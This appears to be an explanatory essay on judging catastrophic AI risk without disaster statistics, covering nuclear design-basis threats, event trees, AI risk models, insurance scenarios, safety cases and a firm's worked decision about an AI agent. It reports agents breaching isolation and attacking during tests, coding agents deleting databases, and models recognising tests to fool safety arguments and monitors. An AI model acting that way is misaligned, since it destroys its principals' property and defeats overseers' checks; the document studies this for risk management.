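Recovery from the 2026 incidents is little evidence for or against the view that AI could eventually kill everyone, because both sides predicted it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to survive the mistakes of systems that aren't yet capable of killing everyone, and so do people who think that systems with that capability will never be built.

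The new behaviour can change her estimate, but the incident reports don't show by how much. Suppose she puts the chance of an irreversible catastrophe at 5%. Her estimate should rise to about 7% if she thinks the Hugging Face breach was 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and to about 14% if she thinks it was three times as likely. To choose between those ratios, she has to judge what more capable systems would do with the same opportunity and whether anyone could still stop them.

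## Methods that combine frequencies with worst cases

Someone deciding whether to approve a nuclear plant or an AI system can't wait for enough catastrophes to estimate how often they happen. Engineers, insurers and regulators have developed several methods for deciding without that estimate. In most of these methods, they use frequencies where there are many past cases, and choose in advance which worst case a system has to withstand or avoid.

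### An attacker chosen in advance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives American nuclear plants a *design-basis threat*, a description of attackers whom they must be able to defeat "with high assurance". Plants use this description to decide how many guards to hire, rather than counting attacks on reactors. NRC regulations have included a design-basis threat since 1979.

The description covers the number of attackers, their training, their weapons and their tactics. These come from judgements about what attackers could do, which the NRC reviews as the threat changes. A 2005 law listed criteria for the regulator to consider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2012). The 2007 version of the description covered attackers who might split into several teams and enter from several directions. World Nuclear News' *NRC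 updates terrorism regulations* reported that it also covered attacks by water or over the internet, and attackers "willing to kill or be killed". Operators use the description to plan defences for their own sites.

Security is easier to test against an opponent specified in advance. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to get past each plant's guards. If it succeeds, that shows that the operator was wrong to claim it was ready.

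NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), the proposed version of the rule, leaves the exact details of the threat to documents that aren't public. If terrorists learned that guards had trained to defeat five attackers, they could bring six. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the number is sensible.

The method fails when attackers are stronger than those described or attack in a way the description leaves out. The 2007 version left out attacks from the air, although most existing plants were not specifically designed to withstand the deliberate crash of a large airliner. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service want the description to include larger and more sophisticated attacks too.

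Plants depend partly on the government for protection against attacks beyond the design-basis threat. A 1967 rule excuses operators from protecting against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign military. Since 2009, however, operators have had to plan how to keep the fuel cool after a fire or explosion destroys a large part of the plant, and such a plan is useful whoever the attacker is.

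The haulage firm could write its own design-basis threat. Its manager might assume a criminal who has an administrator's password and spends a week inside the network before anyone notices, and require that the firm be able to resume deliveries within five days. Hired testers could then play the criminal. The requirement doesn't specify how often such attacks happen, but the manager should still consider that when deciding how much to spend on meeting it.

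### Event trees and defence in depth

Nuclear engineers also plan for accidents, which have no attacker. They use *defence in depth*, which means giving a plant several successive protections so that no single failure releases a lot of radiation. The fuel sits in sealed metal tubes, inside a steel vessel, inside a containment building, and backup cooling takes over if the main supply fails. Regulators require several layers even if a calculation suggests that one would be enough, because the calculation could be wrong.

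Engineers then use probabilities to check how well the layers work together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram. A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted outcome, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree, like the one in the bioterrorism assessment, works forwards. For a reactor, it starts with one initial fault and branches at each safeguard.

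Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once every 20 years on average. It has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing when needed. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until power returns, but it has a 5% chance of failing. If the core is damaged, the containment building has a 10% chance of leaking badly.

| After outside power fails | Calculation | Yearly frequency |
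|---|---|---:|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9996 | about 1 in 20 |
| Both generators fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 | 1 in 53,000 |
| Pump also fails, containment holds | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Containment also fails | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |

The last two rows add up to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of core damage. That is too rare to measure by observing reactors, but power cuts and generator tests happen often enough to count.

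Multiplying the probabilities is right only if the failures are independent. The 0.0004 chance that both generators fail comes from multiplying 2% by 2%. If one power cut in 100 is due to a flood that also disables both generators, that chance rises to about 1%, roughly 26 times as high, and the yearly chance of core damage rises to about 1 in 38,000. If the flood disables the pump as well, the yearly chance of core damage rises to about 1 in 2,000.

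An engineer who ignored the flood could also buy the wrong protection. That engineer would calculate that a third generator in the same basement makes core damage 50 times less likely. But if the flood disables all three generators and leaves the pump working, the third one reduces the risk by less than 4%. Moving one of the original two uphill would instead cut the yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 38,000 to about 1 in 670,000.

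Something similar happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, but one air-cooled generator survived and helped the operators cool two other reactors.

An event tree can only include causes that somebody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues consider event trees reasonable for analysing machines with well-understood parts, but poorly suited to language models, which people use in open-ended settings and whose decisions are hard to inspect.

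### Modelling risk from AI

Researchers are trying to adapt these methods to AI anyway. Jackson and colleagues compared two proposals, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts. Some of the team had helped develop one or the other, so their comparison isn't independent, but most of the paper is about unsolved problems.

In the first proposal, by Murray and colleagues, analysts choose a scenario, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, and estimate how often attackers try it, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage they do. Past data provide a baseline without AI, and experts use AI test results to judge how much AI raises each figure. A computer then samples from the estimates many times to produce a range for yearly damage.

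Jackson's team proposed a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it. It can represent a shared cause directly. But a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes, and experts have to supply most of them.

Most current models of AI risk assume that their quantities are independent, which avoids having to estimate how they are linked. Suppose a cyberattack has four steps and an AI system has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If one underlying skill decides all four, it succeeds 50% of the time. The actual rate is probably in between, since an AI system that writes good malicious software is likely to be good at hiding it too. Estimating the links takes a lot of effort, because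 five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

Another problem is that analysts can model only some of the ways AI might cause a disaster, so the total risk they calculate is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. A minimum can be enough to show that a defence is worth buying, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

Flood insurers can check their predictions against floods, but no one can check these totals, because the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can give an AI system to some novices but not others and compare how well the two groups do at one step of an attack. Even that comparison will become harder to relate to historical data as attackers use AI for more of their work.

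Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce, so some researchers ask language models to play the experts. This is cheap, but it uses AI to estimate the danger of AI. The workshop's participants were more confident about using several models of the same risk. If those risk models give different estimates of the total damage but the same ranking of possible defences, a manager can still choose a defence. She should first check that the models don't all share a doubtful assumption.

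### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Under an American terrorism insurance programme, insurers have to estimate what they would pay after attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the estimate covers damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a recurring process for estimating the risk of AI disasters. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. One team would write a detailed story of a disaster. Separate underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers would combine these estimates with figures for disasters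 that have already happened, publish the result and commission another story.

The expected losses from separate stories add up, as in this invented set of three:

| Scenario | Events per year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment network disabled | 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Power grid attacked | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

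The expected loss is $170 million a year, but no single year would have a loss of that size. If each event costs exactly its average, a given year has a 98.9% chance of no loss, about a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss and about a 0.1% chance of a loss of at least $50 billion. A government that wants to know whether it could pay for a disaster needs this whole distribution.

An analyst who considered only the payment network, because similar failures had happened before, would estimate the expected loss at $20 million. Carpenter and colleagues prove more generally that an analyst who overlooks imagined disasters underestimates the loss, but their proof compares her estimate with the underwriters' estimate, not with the true expected loss. If the epidemic's real frequency is 1 in a million, the true expected loss is $71 million, and her $20 million is closer to it than the underwriters' $170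 million.

It matters who estimates the frequencies, because someone who has spent weeks writing a scenario may come to find it likely, whereas an underwriter with no stake in it can give it a tiny probability. The useful estimate is for all attacks of roughly the kind described, since a bomb at one exact corner at one exact time has practically no chance of happening. If two scenarios cover overlapping kinds of attack, adding their losses counts some losses twice.

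The worst case in this method is the worst story anybody has written, so unimagined disasters add nothing to the total. The mathematics also requires a finite average loss, which very heavy-tailed distributions don't have, and assumes that disasters are independent. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may cluster after someone finds a new technique. They also point out that a misaligned AI might prefer attacks that people haven't imagined, and suggest keeping some stories private.

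Scenarios can be useful even when frequency data are poor, because they break a disaster into steps, and somebody may be able to block one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six kinds of AI catastrophe this way without giving probabilities. Such a map helps people find possible precautions, but they need at least a rough probability to decide which are worth the money.

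### Insuring agents without a claims history

Insurers face a smaller version of the same problem with today's AI agents. Coding agents deleted company databases and people's files in 2025 and 2026, but insurers have no long record of claims from which to set premiums. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used scenarios instead. They priced each job separately, based on the customer, the task and the log of the agent's actions, because the same command might be harmless on a test copy but ruinous at a bank. They took the scale of losses from 31 public cases.

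An insurance contract fixes the insurer's worst case by limiting what it pays, but the limit doesn't reduce the total loss. If a policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit, a $500,000 loss costs the insurer $100,000 and the customer $400,000.

In a simulated set of customers, pricing each job separately cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. But Xu and colleagues measured the error against losses that their own rules had assigned, so the result doesn't show that the premiums would match real claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that those rules produced, which is stronger evidence for the rules than for the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence about which policies work better, not as final prices.

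The insurer could prevent losses only by requiring a review or a restricted environment before an agent took a risky action, not by setting better prices. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, these controls cut the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%.

Xu and colleagues also give a formula for losses that hit every customer at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty model update raises the average loss per customer from $100 to $10,000. However many customers the insurer has, the standard deviation of the average loss can't fall below:

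√(0.01 × 0.99) × ($10,000 − $100) ≈ $985

That is about five times the expected loss of $199, so the insurer needs large reserves, a cap on its payments or help from the government.

The method covers agents with defined tasks and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that improve themselves or create new goals because they have no comparable histories, but much of the worry about catastrophe concerns these agents.

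### Arguing that a system is safe

Regulators in some dangerous industries make a company explain why its system is safe before using it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases for the most capable AI systems, to inform decisions about development, including training, as well as release. The Hugging Face breach is a good reason for the wider scope. OpenAI's agents attacked during internal tests, so a safety case written only for the product's release would have come too late.

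If the haulage firm wanted to use an AI agent, its safety case might claim that the agent can't destroy the business. Two smaller claims could support this: the agent can't reach the backups, and staff can rebuild everything from them within five days. The evidence might be a report from testers who tried to reach the backups and failed, and a rehearsal of the rebuild. The case should also state its assumptions, for example that nobody will give the agent new permissions. A critic can then challenge each claim, piece of evidence or assumption separately.

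Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for a safety case, and the safety case as an explanation of how that evidence supports a decision. The safety case doesn't generate numbers itself. In a safety case, the worst case is whatever the main claim rules out, so a danger left out of that claim may get no attention.

Arguments can also fail together. Suppose a developer argues that its model has no harmful aims and that a monitor would catch it if it did. If both arguments rest on tests that the model can recognise as tests, one mistake undermines both. The developer also has an interest in a favourable conclusion. Workshop participants wanted independent evaluators, and thought that an organisation selling services to a developer shouldn't later audit it.

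### Limits based on possible harm

Many AI developers have policies that require action when a model becomes capable of causing severe harm, even if no such harm has ever happened. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers and found that all three had set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were inadequate. The developers test a model in ways meant to bring out its full abilities. If it crosses a *capability threshold*, such as being able to give serious help with a biological weapon, they have to strengthen their safeguards or stop.

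California's law on advanced AI uses a harm threshold to define catastrophic risk, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as a risk that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers catastrophic risks under that law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. The company still bases its management of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework.

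Lawmakers chose the threshold figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, which could not have come from any record of AI disasters. Society would recover from an event of that size. The threshold is useful for deciding which risks deserve a careful assessment, but it puts a billion-dollar accident and human extinction in the same category, so it can't be used to decide how much more to spend on preventing extinction.

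Capability thresholds have other weaknesses. A test may show that a model can help someone build a weapon without showing how likely anyone is to build one. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" leave the developer to decide how much help is too much. Developers can also revise their own policies, so one that reaches a threshold may be able to raise it.

### One decision that uses both kinds of evidence

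Suppose the haulage firm is deciding how much freedom to give an AI agent that would handle its bookings and payments. After a trial, the manager expects about 20 mistakes a year at $1,500 each if the agent acts alone, and fewer if staff approve its work. She can treat these mistakes as an ordinary annual loss expectancy. She also works out the most damage the agent could do with the access it has.

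| Arrangement | Yearly saving | Expected mistakes | Net benefit | Worst loss possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent drafts, staff approve | $60,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | $20,000 |
| Agent acts alone, no access to backups | $140,000 | $30,000 | $110,000 | $1.1 million |
| Agent acts alone, full access | $170,000 | $30,000 | $140,000 | $10 million |

The firm could survive a loss of up to $2 million using its savings and insurance, so she sets that as the limit. She rules out full access because the agent could delete both the firm's data and the backups, and the loss could exceed the limit. Of the remaining arrangements, she picks the one with the highest net benefit, which lets the agent act alone without access to the backups.

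The limit costs the firm $30,000 a year, the difference in net benefit between the last two rows. Full access would be better on average only if the yearly chance of the worst case were below about 0.34%, which is $30,000 divided by the extra $8.9 million the firm could lose. By the rule of three, she would need nearly 900 years without a disaster to establish that. Paying $30,000 is reasonable for a firm that earns $20 million a year and can't estimate the chance.

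A limit can also be too strict. If she had set it at $1 million, she would have had to choose the arrangement in which staff approve everything, giving up another $55,000 a year to avoid a loss the firm could survive.

The worst loss is $1.1 million only if the agent can't reach the backups. OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents failed before the Hugging Face breach. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the agent tries to delete everything, and a 5% chance that the barrier around the backups fails when it tries. The yearly chance of ruin is then 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 100 under full access. Ruin is still possible, so the manager should have testers attack the barrier, and repeat the test whenever the agent or its permissions change.

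If every option could ruin the firm, including doing without the agent, the limit would exclude them all. She would then have to compare the options' chances of ruin. If she could give only ranges for those chances, she might use robust optimization.

The owners of the haulage firm can choose their own limit because they would bear most of the loss. An AI developer could cause far more harm to other people than it could pay for. If it set a limit based on what it could survive, it would have too little reason to prevent the largest losses. This is an argument for having a regulator set the limit, as the NRC does for attacks on reactors.
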